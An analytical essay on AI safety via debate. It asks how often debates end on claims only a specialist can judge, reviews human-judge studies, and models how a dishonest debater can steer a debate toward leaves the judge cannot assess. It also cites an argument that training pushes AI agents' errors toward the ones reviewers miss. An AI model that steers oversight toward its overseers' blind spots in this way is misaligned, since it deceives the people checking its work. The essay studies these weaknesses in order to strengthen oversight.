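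Some of these debates could have ended in claims only a specialist can judge. One of the claims debated is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Suppose the honest debater cites a laboratory test of how much each material lets through, and the opponent cites a trial in which people with cloth masks caught the virus no more often than people with surgical masks. A layperson can follow the reply that the claim is about blocking particles, not about who fell ill. But if the opponent then says the laboratory used particles of the wrong size, the judge needs to know which sizes matter, and a citation may not settle that in 11 minutes.

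Rahman and colleagues classified the debaters' methods but did not sort the verdicts by the claim that decided each debate. The most common method was to present conflicting evidence, which two AI raters both detected in about two-thirds of cases. So a typical judge had to weigh one source against another, which Goldman thought novices were poorly equipped to do.

One result suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the main problem. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates, and it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. This judge had the same training as the debaters. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the team told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs would, and told the debaters about that person too. These instructions gave it no more knowledge of virology, but they may have changed how it read the arguments. A virologist might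 still have done much better.

In a 2026 trial, Carro and colleagues chose ten topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic airliners. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge saw only one debate, so that nobody could apply what they had learned from an earlier one, as judges in Rahman's study could.

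The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is large, but the first figure is below 50% because the team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will get most questions about them wrong. The percentages would fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges, and in a sample of that size the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but we can't be confident that they did better than chance afterwards.

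When several judges voted, with confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy was 65.3%, well short of the 95% or more that Khan's judges reached by voting. Voting helps less when each judge is only slightly better than chance, and it can't add knowledge that none of the judges has.

Even these questions mostly don't need a specialist. Anybody with an encyclopaedia could quickly look up whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded early research. The judges had never come across the subject, which is a third kind of gap and much easier to close than a lack of training. With web access, few of these claims would still need an expert to judge them.

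None of the debate studies that Carro and colleagues review appears to have had lay people judge debates about graduate-level medicine, law or mathematics. The trials with human judges score them against an answer key, as Kenton and colleagues did with their AI judges, and leave out the part of the sandwiching design in which specialists judge the same debates. So when one of Rahman's judges picked the wrong side, we don't know whether a virologist reading the same transcript would have picked the right one.

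## How often do judges fail on claims that need no specialist knowledge?

A virologist judging the COVID-19 debates might have avoided some of the wrong verdicts, but probably not all, because people also misjudge claims that take no training to understand.

In the GPT-4 Turbo debates about short stories, 12% of the verdicts were wrong. Other material that needs no training gives much higher figures.

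### One step of an argument about a film

In January 2020, Ought, an organisation that studied how to split hard thinking into small pieces, published an experiment based on Roger Ebert's film reviews. One of its employees read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The employee built a small argument tree for the claim, with a few subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

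Each participant saw one step of a tree at a time, without the review or the other steps. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and said how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step. The researchers accepted a claim only if the participants thought every step in its tree was likely.

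The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. Without an argument to read, the participants were only guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

The arguments helped a little. The researchers' best method of combining the participants' judgements accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. It used almost the lowest estimate for each step and accepted the step if that estimate was above 23%, but the researchers chose this method after seeing the data. Three other methods were right between 55% and 67% of the time.

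To study the mistakes, the researchers used a more ordinary rule, accepting a step if the 25th percentile of its estimates was above 50%. By this rule, the procedure accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so 21 of the 49 verdicts were wrong.

Judging these steps required no knowledge of cinema. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations from Ebert's review called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, and elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Such hints were scattered through the review, and the opponent couldn't fit them into a 200-character quotation. Given the quotations, it was reasonable for a participant to think the claim was probably true, and a professional critic who hadn't seen the film or the review would probably have thought so too.

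In another case, the participants could have spotted the mistake. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and that he was excited the film was spreading despite the ban. They didn't include that the politics was the reason for his excitement, and in fact the reason was the film's artistic approach to history. The participants missed this gap, and the opponent couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

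Participants' failure to notice missing evidence contributed to 8 of the 9 wrong acceptances, and so did overly complicated steps. Of the 12 true claims that the procedure rejected, 6 had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review, for example, praised a film only by describing its scenes at length. In 8 of the 12, the person who built the tree had made a mistake, such as writing a claim whose truth was debatable.

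Half of the true claims passed all of their roughly four steps. If each step had the same, independent chance of passing, that chance was about 85%, since 0.85 to the fourth power is about one half. Excluding the 8 trees in which the author made a mistake, 12 of 16 survived, which raises the chance to about 93%. By this estimate, participants wrongly rejected between 7% and 15% of sound steps, although the steps were in plain English and concerned nothing harder than a film review.

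This is a rough figure from a small experiment. The people who wrote the claims knew its purpose and picked claims that suited small trees. The figure also leaves out the opposite mistake, accepting a bad step, which was common. On average, participants thought most steps were more likely true than not, even for claims written to be false.

### The colonel's pockets

Participants in the film experiment might have done better if they had seen the whole argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave judges complete debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit. The other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the stories' website most suspected, so the wrong answer was tempting even to people who had the whole story. Each debater described the scene, made an accusation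 and then replied to the other side, using only facts from the story. The judges read the debate but not the story.

The team wanted to know whether a debater could win votes through style. It wrote 64 altered versions of the debates, in which one side kept returning to the facts it had stated at the start, argued at unnecessary length, relied on a logical fallacy or used technical-sounding jargon. In half of them, the altered side accused the real culprit. The team tried each version on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it.

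Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of about six points. All four kinds of alteration seemed to help that side, but none had a clear effect when analysed separately.

The percentages that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 153 of the 297 judges of altered debates were right (52%), as were about 37 of the 72 judges of unaltered debates (51%). Both rates are about what guessing would produce. Style did move votes, but it doesn't explain the low overall accuracy, because the alterations helped the right side as often as the wrong one.

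A more likely reason is that detective stories contain clues meant to mislead. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, one debater pointed to heel marks in the carpet and the other to a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets, who could easily have hidden the necklace. Both clues were easy to understand, and the judge had to decide which one mattered. Among judges who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence named the culprit, compared with 4 of the other 16. Accuracy also varied by story, from 72% in one about a missing quarterback to 29% in one about a missing briefcase.

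Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. But the honest debater always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and always second in the other two. With only four stories, we can't tell whether speaking first helped or whether those two stories were easier.

The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Of the 297 judges of altered debates, 86 chose 6 or 7, and fewer than half of them were right. With a group this small, their true accuracy could be slightly above 50%, but they clearly had little reason to be so sure. By contrast, Carro and colleagues, whose judges read debates about little-known technology, found that highly confident verdicts were more reliable. This may be because judges who lack information become sure when they find some, whereas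 a misleading clue makes judges both wrong and confident.

Experience didn't help either. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, while those who said they knew little about them were right 58% of the time. That gap could be due to chance, since it was one of several comparisons. People who had judged debates before did no better than those who hadn't.

If an experimenter took every wrong verdict here as a sign that the debate had ended in a claim only a specialist can judge, they would count about half of the debates as ending that way. The true number is probably zero.

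### Psychologists and first-year students

*Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts* (von der Muehlen, Richter and colleagues, 2016) compared specialists and non-specialists on the same material, which neither of the earlier experiments did. The participants were 20 first-year psychology students and 20 psychologists who had a doctorate or were close to finishing one.

All participants read two texts of about 400 words on theories of smoking and marked each sentence as plausible or implausible. Each text contained five faulty arguments. One was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it, which only restates the claim. Another was that interest in smoking grows towards the end of adolescence because the share of teenagers who smoke falls from 80% to 50%. The researchers chose faults that people can detect without training in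 argument. They told participants to ignore their own knowledge and opinions and judge only whether the arguments held together.

The psychologists were right about 80% of the time and the students about 70%. The error rates in the table below are based on figures in von der Muehlen's dissertation, which contains the full study.

| Task | Students wrong | Psychologists wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
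| All arguments | 29% | 19% | 10 points |
| Faulty arguments | 42% | 24% | 18 points |
| Sound arguments | 19% | 15% | 4 points |
| Naming the type of fault | 61% | 40% | 21 points |

The four-point difference on sound arguments could be due to chance. Overall, the psychologists made about two-thirds as many errors as the students. They missed about a quarter of the faulty arguments, although the texts were about their own subject and finding the faults took no special knowledge. The 18-point difference on faulty arguments is probably the more relevant figure, because a debate judge has to recognise bad arguments.

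The participants thought aloud while reading one of the texts. The psychologists checked whether the reason supported the conclusion in 47% of their judgements, and the students did so in 12%. The students more often relied on intuition, with remarks such as "that just doesn't sound plausible to me". Participants were right 90% of the time when they made the check and 75% when they didn't. Checking explained only part of the psychologists' advantage. The psychologists also spent longer on each sentence, about 34 seconds compared with 24 for the students.

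So part of the gap comes from care, which anyone can take. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, a summary of the study for the British Psychological Society, notes that the psychologists may have been keener to do well and follow the instructions, and that people who judge arguments well may be more likely to become scientists. A student with ten more seconds and a reminder to compare each reason with its conclusion might have caught up a little. If so, even the difference between the two groups overstates how much the task needed a psychologist.

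### Lay error minus expert error

Let *e*<sub>N</sub> be the share of non-specialists who misjudge a leaf and *e*<sub>S</sub> the share of specialists who misjudge the same leaf. The lay error then has two parts:

*e*<sub>N</sub> = *e*<sub>S</sub> + (*e*<sub>N</sub> − *e*<sub>S</sub>)

Some of a lay judge's error would remain if a specialist took the judge's place. It comes from things such as loose wording, missing context, misleading clues and mistakes in the answer key. Only the rest, the lay error minus the expert error, reflects the need for a specialist.

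Suppose 40% of laypeople misjudge a claim about kidney disease. If 5% of kidney specialists misjudge it too, the difference is 35 points, and the judge badly needs a specialist. If 35% of specialists misjudge it, the difference is 5 points, and rewriting the claim would probably help more than hiring one.

A large difference between laypeople's and specialists' error rates doesn't by itself mean that only specialists can judge a claim. If 60% of laypeople and 30% of specialists get a claim wrong, the difference is 30 points, but specialists can't judge it reliably either.

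The subtraction is fair only if both groups see the same material and have the same amount of time. In the film experiment, the people who wrote the false claims were surer than the participants that those claims were false, but the writers had read the whole review, so the difference comes from access to the text rather than training.

A similar problem arises when specialists judge a debate. A virologist who reads a debate about cloth masks may already know the answer and pick the right side without assessing the claim on which the debate ended. It would be better to show both groups the whole transcript for context, then ask them only about that last claim.

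Testing chemists as a third group could help separate the effects of knowledge and care, because chemists are used to checking evidence but have no training in virology. If they judged the claim as well as the virologists, the virologists' advantage over the public would have little to do with knowing about viruses. Von der Muehlen suggests a similar test for the psychologists, using texts from outside their field, because it isn't clear whether their skill was general.

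For the debate trials with human judges, we have error rates only for lay judges. They were wrong 12% of the time in the debates about short stories and 48% of the time in Liu and colleagues' study, although anyone can follow both kinds of story. Mistakes unrelated to specialist knowledge could therefore explain the error rates in between, which were 30% in Rahman and colleagues' study and 42% in Carro and colleagues'.

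The lay error rate is the most that switching to specialists could remove. Replacing the lay judges in the COVID-19 debates with virologists could have lowered the error rate by at most 30 percentage points. If the virologists had erred as often as the psychologists did on the texts about smoking, the rate would have fallen by about 11 points.

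## How common are expert-only claims, on present evidence?

The question can mean what share of all leaves are expert-only, or what share of debates a judge has to decide on an expert-only leaf. These shares can be very different. Suppose an argument tree has 60 leaves and 3 of them, or 5%, are expert-only. If debates ended at random leaves, judges would also decide 5% of them on an expert-only leaf. But debaters choose which branches to follow. The share of debates could approach 100% if a dishonest debater could always steer to one of those three leaves, or stay near zero if an honest debater could always support the answer by another route.

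The share of debates that end in an expert-only claim matters more for supervision than the share of leaves that are expert-only, because the judge rules on one leaf and never sees most of the others. But the second share is easier to measure, since researchers can draw a tree once and test its leaves separately.

No study found so far reports either share, including work from 2025 and 2026 that labels individual claims, though a count may exist outside the literature on debate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives part of the reason. Repeatable trials that compare laypeople with specialists are hard to set up, so researchers usually use hidden short stories instead. The talk lists this reliance on one kind of material as a gap in the evidence.

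### Working backwards from accuracy

Without a count, we can try to infer the share of debates from how often judges are right. Suppose a share *q* of two-choice debates ends on a claim that the judge cannot assess, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. In all other debates the judge is right with probability *a*. Overall accuracy is then *A* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*/2, which gives

*q* = (*a* − *A*)/(*a* − 0.5)

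For debates about short stories, Michael and colleagues report that judges were right 84% of the time and could have reached at most about 92.5% with the whole story. So *q* = 0.085/0.425 = 20%.

The 20% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the judge guesses on such claims. If the liar always fools the judge on them, *q* = (*a* − *A*)/*a*, or about 9%. If the judge can't assess the claim but still picks the right side 75% of the time, perhaps by noticing contradictions elsewhere, *q* = 0.085/0.175, or about 49%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closest to the truth. The sample also had only 154 debates, so the margin of error around 84% is about six points. That alone means the 20% could be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

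These figures can't be applied to medicine or physics, and they are probably too high even for short stories. Anyone who reads the story can settle claims about it, so the true share is close to zero. The formula counts every mistake as an expert-only claim, including those made by judges who stopped after one round and by honest debaters who overlooked the best quotation. The better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, which gives a share below 6%. The two best were right in all 36 of their debates, which gives −18%. Some of that is luck, since we are picking the best judges after seeing their scores, but a true share can't be negative, so the formula is also measuring something else.

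The formula does worse if *a* comes from a different study. Judges of the GPT-4 Turbo debates about short stories were right 88% of the time. If we use that as *a* for the detective-story debates, where 52% of verdicts were right, we get an estimate of about 95% for the share of debates that ended on a claim the judge couldn't assess, although the stories took no training to follow. For the little-known technologies that Carro and colleagues chose, the estimate is 80%, even though an encyclopaedia would settle most of the questions.

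Data from Carro and colleagues suggest that counting the verdicts that judges report being unsure about wouldn't be a good way to estimate how many claims they can't judge. Judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in about 28% of their verdicts, and a quarter of those verdicts were wrong.

Accuracy does give us a ceiling, though. If judges guess on a share *q* of debates, they get about *q*/2 of all debates wrong by guessing. That can't exceed the total error rate, 1 − *A*, so *q* can be at most 2(1 − *A*). This is 32% for Michael's debates between people, 60% for the COVID-19 debates and 85% for the debates about little-known technologies. The ceiling applies only to claims on which judges can do no better than guess. If the required accuracy is 90%, claims that laypeople judge correctly 70% of the time are also expert-only, and these could be more common than the ceiling allows.

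For a specialist field, *a* should be specialists' accuracy on the same transcripts, which the trials with lay judges didn't measure. Suppose kidney specialists pick the right side in 90% of a set of medical debates and laypeople do so in 75%. If the two groups do equally well when the final claim is easy, and laypeople guess when it is expert-only, then *q* = 0.15/(0.9 − 0.5), or 37.5%.

### Claims that specialists have checked one by one

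Other researchers have asked specialists about single claims, without any debate. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), people in 32 fields wrote questions from their own work, then rated each sentence of AI systems' answers. Every rater had formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience. They labelled just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be more certain in a short time, so the other sentences include many that a specialist could have settled with more time.

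No laypeople rated the same sentences, so we can't tell from the ratings which ones needed a specialist. The ratings of sources are a little more useful. The specialists found that the cited source failed to fully support the sentence for about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal ones. A layperson who had only that source could not have confirmed those claims. They aren't necessarily expert-only, because a better source might exist. Today's systems also probably cite more accurately than those of 2023. Nor can we conclude that laypeople could confirm the other two-thirds, since they may not recognise that a source supports a claim.

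*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides labels that are closer to verdicts on leaves. The team had AI models write arguments for both answers to 113 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly defined grammar. Two specialists, or three in law, reviewed every sentence and noted whether it was illogical, untrue or misleading. The reviewers often used the internet, and some asked colleagues. The team then measured how often a specialist agreed with the labels, excluding sentences on which the reviewers had disagreed. In surgery, the team used the majority vote of three clinicians.

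| Field | Sentences | Reviewers split | Specialist matched the agreed label | Specialist named the agreed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and evidence law | 522 | 20% | 90% | 59% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 16% | 92% | 87% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 20% | 91% | 85% |

We can't tell from the splits which sentences are beyond specialists. If 90% of specialists would agree on the verdict for each sentence, two reviewers chosen at random would still split on 18% of sentences (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), about the rate in Lojban and surgery. The 90% assumption fits the fourth column, where specialists match the agreed label about 90% of the time.

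Specialists are about 90% accurate on these sentences, so if we require 90% accuracy, a small change in the requirement would move many sentences into or out of the expert-only group. If we require 99%, as the physics trees often did, few of the sentences would be expert-only, because specialists would fail too.

In the law row, lawyers mostly agreed that a sentence was wrong, but in about four cases in ten they gave a different reason. A lay judge could therefore usually depend on a lawyer's answer about whether a disputed sentence was sound, but often not on the lawyer's explanation of what was wrong with it.

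### What laypeople could do in the same fields

In a separate study, *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave laypeople two-choice questions from these four fields. Specialists wrote or checked the questions, and the team reworded the legal and medical ones so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online were right 55% of the time on their own. They then questioned an AI model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. That group ended up right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a gap that could be due to chance. Anyone who had accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%.

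In the second experiment, ten people without AI help spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions on the web. They were also right 73% of the time. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen an AI model's answer before doing their research.

If people know some of the answers and guess the rest, a score of 55% on two-choice questions means they know 10% of the answers, and a score of 73% means they know 46%. So web research may have put about a third of the questions within a layperson's reach. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different people and partly different questions, and because the 73% is an average over only ten people, with a margin of error of about nine points.

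The best researcher got 43 of the 48 questions right, just under 90%. A count of expert-only claims would therefore depend heavily on whether "non-specialist" meant the average participant or the most capable one. Recchia and colleagues don't report whether the ten did better in law than in surgery.

We can't subtract one study's result from the other's, because specialists judged single sentences, while laypeople judged whole questions that no opponent had narrowed down.

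Whether a claim needs a specialist can depend on which tools the judge may use. Some questions in *FindTheFlaws* present two Lojban sentences, one a scrambled copy of the other, and the task is to pick the grammatical one. Recchia and colleagues verified the correct sentences with a program that checks Lojban grammar. Judges would need to have studied the language to answer these questions unless they were allowed to run the program, which would settle them in seconds. Even so, one reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 Lojban questions because both sentences broke certain rules, and the other reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

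Another part of *FindTheFlaws* comes closest to a ready-made test of expert-only claims. It contains step-by-step solutions that lead to wrong answers for 191 of the hardest GPQA questions. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to make the first error in each solution subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the web, and the specialists edited most of the solutions. The data record the step where each solution first goes wrong, so an experimenter could show that step to laypeople and count how many spot the mistake. Recchia and colleagues tested AI models on these solutions but not laypeople, so we know only that specialists meant the errors to be hard to see.

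### When specialists can't settle the claim either

Several recent studies suggest that specialists often can't reliably settle claims in their own fields. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area and chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were secret tests with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right.

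Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI system disputed some of the recorded verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. The same specialists, judging the same claims, would therefore fall well short of a 90% requirement when working alone but just meet it when given evidence. A debate opponent also gives the judge evidence, which may help laypeople as well as specialists.

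The way Huang and colleagues made the test claims also suggests that a claim can look expert-only to someone searching a long report for mistakes, yet be quite easy to judge for someone whom an opponent has directed to the right place. They made most of the claims by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. This took little knowledge of the subject, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. People without the specialists' training could see the error once they knew where it was, while the specialists often missed it.

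The specialist's own area also has to match the claim closely. *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of chemistry questions that ask for explanations, reports that eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 of its questions, while one of them scored 94.1% on the questions from his own area. A count that used any available chemist as its specialist would class many of these claims as ones that nobody can settle, although they would be expert-only if chemists were matched to their own areas.

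Even a specialist in the right field may be unable to settle some medical claims. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) reports low agreement among five experts who each judged the same five claims from the same research abstracts, even after the team had revised the task several times in response to the experts' comments. It warns against generalising from so few claims.

Clinicians did poorly on exam questions too. Recchia and colleagues had doctors answer 319 medical questions, most of them chosen because an AI model had got them wrong. The doctors could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but every one of them matched the answer key less than 60% of the time. This may be partly because most of them trained in Britain and the questions follow American practice. On 97 questions, neither of the two doctors who answered gave the official answer. A lay judge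 would struggle to settle those questions, and a doctor would not reliably do better.

### How to count them directly

A direct count would start with questions that people ask in fields such as medicine, law, physics and mathematics, instead of puzzles chosen because they suit debate. Skilled debaters would break both the honest and the dishonest answer into full trees of claims. They would stop dividing a claim when they expected a layperson could judge it or when they reached a fixed length limit, and they would record which. Laypeople and specialists would then judge the same leaves in the same words, with the rest of the argument available for context. Both groups would get ten minutes and a web browser, and the experimenters would record the time people took. In the web-research experiment, some participants were allowed to go beyond 20 minutes, but few did.

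Small groups of judges would produce many false positives. Suppose ten laypeople judge each leaf, and the experimenters class it as expert-only if fewer than nine are right. A leaf that 95% of laypeople would judge correctly would be misclassified about 9% of the time by chance. The experimenters could therefore class 9% of leaves as expert-only in a field that has none. If they gave each of those leaves to ten new people and counted it only if fewer than nine were right again, the figure would drop below 1%. A leaf on which laypeople can only guess would still be classed as expert-only about 98% of the time.

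Only leaves that fail twice need specialists, which limits the specialist time required. With 500 leaves per field, the first round takes about 830 hours of laypeople's time. If a fifth of the leaves fail, retesting them takes about 170 more hours, and having ten specialists judge each leaf that fails again takes at most about another 170. If 10% of the 500 leaves were expert-only, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. That assumes the leaves are independent, so it would be better to take ten leaves from each of fifty trees than fifty leaves from each of ten.

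The experimenters would also need to check the specialists. They could mix in claims with known answers, as Huang and colleagues did, and let specialists revise their verdicts when someone produces better evidence. A third group from a neighbouring field would help to separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of taking more care. Nobody should be shown an AI system's answer, because in the second *Confirmation bias* experiment, people who saw the model's answer and then searched the web became more confident in it even when it was wrong.

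This would give the share of leaves that only an expert can judge. To find the share of debates that end on such leaves, the experimenters would also have to run debates on the same questions, record the leaf where each debate ended, and test that leaf in the same way if it wasn't already in the tree. The dishonest debater should have a strong incentive to look for leaves the judge can't settle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that, in its own protocol, any limit on the error rate has to hold after every possible conversation, because an AI system's answers can influence what the person asks next. An error rate measured on randomly chosen leaves would not meet that condition.

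In an exchange about prover–estimator debate, a protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments, Barnes said she favoured debate experiments with trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each question, and counting them as successful only if the judges reach the right answer very reliably. The usual alternative is to test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She argued that this takes many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

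Another researcher in the exchange thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and wanted better sets of questions. One suggestion was to ask whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the debate would be about which proof a textbook writer would find more natural. Such questions would probably produce many expert-only leaves, because people learn what makes a proof natural by reading many proofs.

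Counting leaves takes hundreds of examples, too many for experimenters to give each one the attention that Barnes wants. But they could follow her advice for the leaves that fail twice. There would be perhaps fifty of those in each field, few enough to sit down with judges and find out what the judges were missing.

### What can be said field by field

In the table, "measured" means that a study reports the result. "Inferred" means that the result follows from how the material works, or from a measurement if we assume that laypeople either know an answer or guess. "Guessed" means that nobody has tested it.

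| Field | Measured | Inferred | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Lay judges were right in 84% and 88% of debates, and neither team traced an error to missing specialist knowledge. | Expert-only claims decide almost no debates. | The same is true of most disputes about what a document in plain language says. |
| Law, surgery and Lojban together | Laypeople were right 55% of the time unaided and 73% after web research. | With web research, laypeople could only guess on about half of the questions. | Debate would reduce that share, and more so in law than in surgery. |
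| Lojban grammar | Specialists matched the agreed labels 92% of the time. | Anyone with the grammar program can settle whether most sentences are grammatical. | Few claims are expert-only with the program, and most are without it. |
| Medical evidence | Five experts agreed poorly on five claims. | Some disputed claims defeat specialists too, so they are not expert-only. | Expert-only claims are common where the dispute is about how evidence applies to one patient. |
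| COVID-19 claims | Lay judges were right in 70% of debates. | Judges could only guess in at most 60% of debates. | The true share is much lower, because misreading and prior beliefs also cause errors. |
| Graduate-level science | Outsiders with web access got 34% of four-choice questions right, and specialists 65%. | Most whole questions are beyond a layperson working alone. | A good debater could reduce many of them to a formula that the judge can look up. |
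| Physics puzzles | Nobody has tested the leaves. | At least one way of arguing the "Three bergs" puzzle leads to a claim that its designers expected a judge to reject. | Few leaves are expert-only at 90% accuracy, and many are at 99%. |

Law may have fewer expert-only claims than surgery because more of its evidence is written down. A lawyer can usually cite a statute or case that an opponent can also quote, although the judge may still have to decide whether the rule covers the facts. Surgeons rely more on what they have seen and felt during operations, and much of that has never been written down.

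Nobody knows how many sound beliefs lack a short argument that an honest debater can defend before a layperson. Barnes said in the same exchange that examples, such as the self-taught translation system, are easy to think of but may be relatively rare.

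## How much harm can a small share of such claims do, and what can be done about them?

The share of expert-only leaves can understate the danger, because a dishonest debater who can steer the debate needs only one. How often a tree contains one depends partly on its size.

If each leaf is expert-only with probability *s*, independently of the others, a tree of *n* leaves has at least one expert-only leaf with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Nobody has measured *s*, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

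| Share of leaves that are expert-only | Leaves in the tree | Chance that the tree has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 60 | 45% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 5% | 60 | 95% |

With 20 leaves and *s* = 5%, a debate that ends at a random leaf has a 5% chance of ending at one that only an expert can judge, but a dishonest debater who steers the debate can reach one 64% of the time. If the judge guesses at these leaves, the dishonest debater wins 2.5% of debates this way when the leaf is random and 32% when they steer.

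### When the formula misleads

Expert-only leaves probably aren't independent, because a judge who doesn't know how muscle affects a kidney test will struggle with every claim that depends on it. At 5%, a tree of 20 leaves has one expert-only leaf on average. The share of trees exposed could be anywhere from 5%, if the expert-only leaves were all in trees that contained nothing else, to 100%, if every tree had exactly one. The 64% expected if leaves were independent lies between these extremes. An average over several fields could also hide one field where nearly every tree is exposed.

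To do harm, an expert-only leaf must also meet two conditions. The wrong answer has to depend on it, and the dishonest debater has to be able to take the false side without contradicting something the judge already knows. In the dispute about the woman with kidney disease, her true filtration rate meets both. A layperson may also be unable to judge which of two formulas the laboratory should have used, but if both give 38, the dishonest debater gains nothing by arguing about it. If one expert-only leaf in five meets both conditions, the effective share falls from 5% to 1%, and the exposure of a tree with 20 leaves falls from 64% to 18%.

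This discount applies to trees that honest debaters write. A dishonest debater who writes a tree for a wrong answer has to include a false step somewhere, and can put it where the judge is least able to spot the error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training pushes the mistakes of AI agents that do research towards the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

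Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally answer from the final questions that trained debaters put to them. People could be wrong on one ordinary question in a thousand and still be wrong on most of the final questions, if the debaters have learned to end on the ones people get wrong. Researchers may not know what the ordinary questions are, but they can observe which questions trained debaters end on, so they could test those on specialists.

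### Who chooses the branch

If a debate runs for three rounds and splits every claim into four subclaims, it ends in 64 claims. In this example, one of them is useful to the dishonest debater, and only a specialist can judge it.

| Who picks the subclaim in each round | Chance of ending at that leaf |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater | 100% |
| Whichever debater wins a coin toss | 12.5% |
| Nobody, because the rules pick at random | 1.6% |

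The coin-toss figure assumes that the honest debater sees the danger and steers away from it whenever they can, so the dishonest debater has to win all three tosses. An honest debater who doesn't see it and picks at random will sometimes move towards it by accident. The debate then has a 5/8 chance of staying on course for the leaf in each round, and it ends there 24% of the time.

Random picking stops the honest debater from pointing the judge to a mistake, even though it looks like the safest option. If one of the 64 leaves in a dishonest tree is false, random picking will find it in about one debate in 64. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the general rule that with *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, training needs about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to expose the flaw once.

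According to Barnes and Christiano, OpenAI's team instead asked both debaters after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ended. If only one would, that debater chose the branch, and if both would, one of them was picked at random to choose.

Letting debaters give up points to break a claim down further helps an honest debater who is stuck at a claim the judge can't assess, but it is a weak defence against steering. Suppose a win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 point and each choice subtracts 0.05. Three choices subtract 0.15 points, so steering is worthwhile whenever it raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning by more than 7.5 percentage points. A larger penalty would deter more steering, but it would also discourage the honest debater from continuing.

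### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. It lets the prover, the debater who made the argument, choose which branch the debate follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
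3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the claim above. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she takes points from him. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points to him.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round a human judges the leaf, and the points depend on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

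Alice also earns a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes grow each round, so if Bob lies consistently until the end, he loses more there than he gained earlier.

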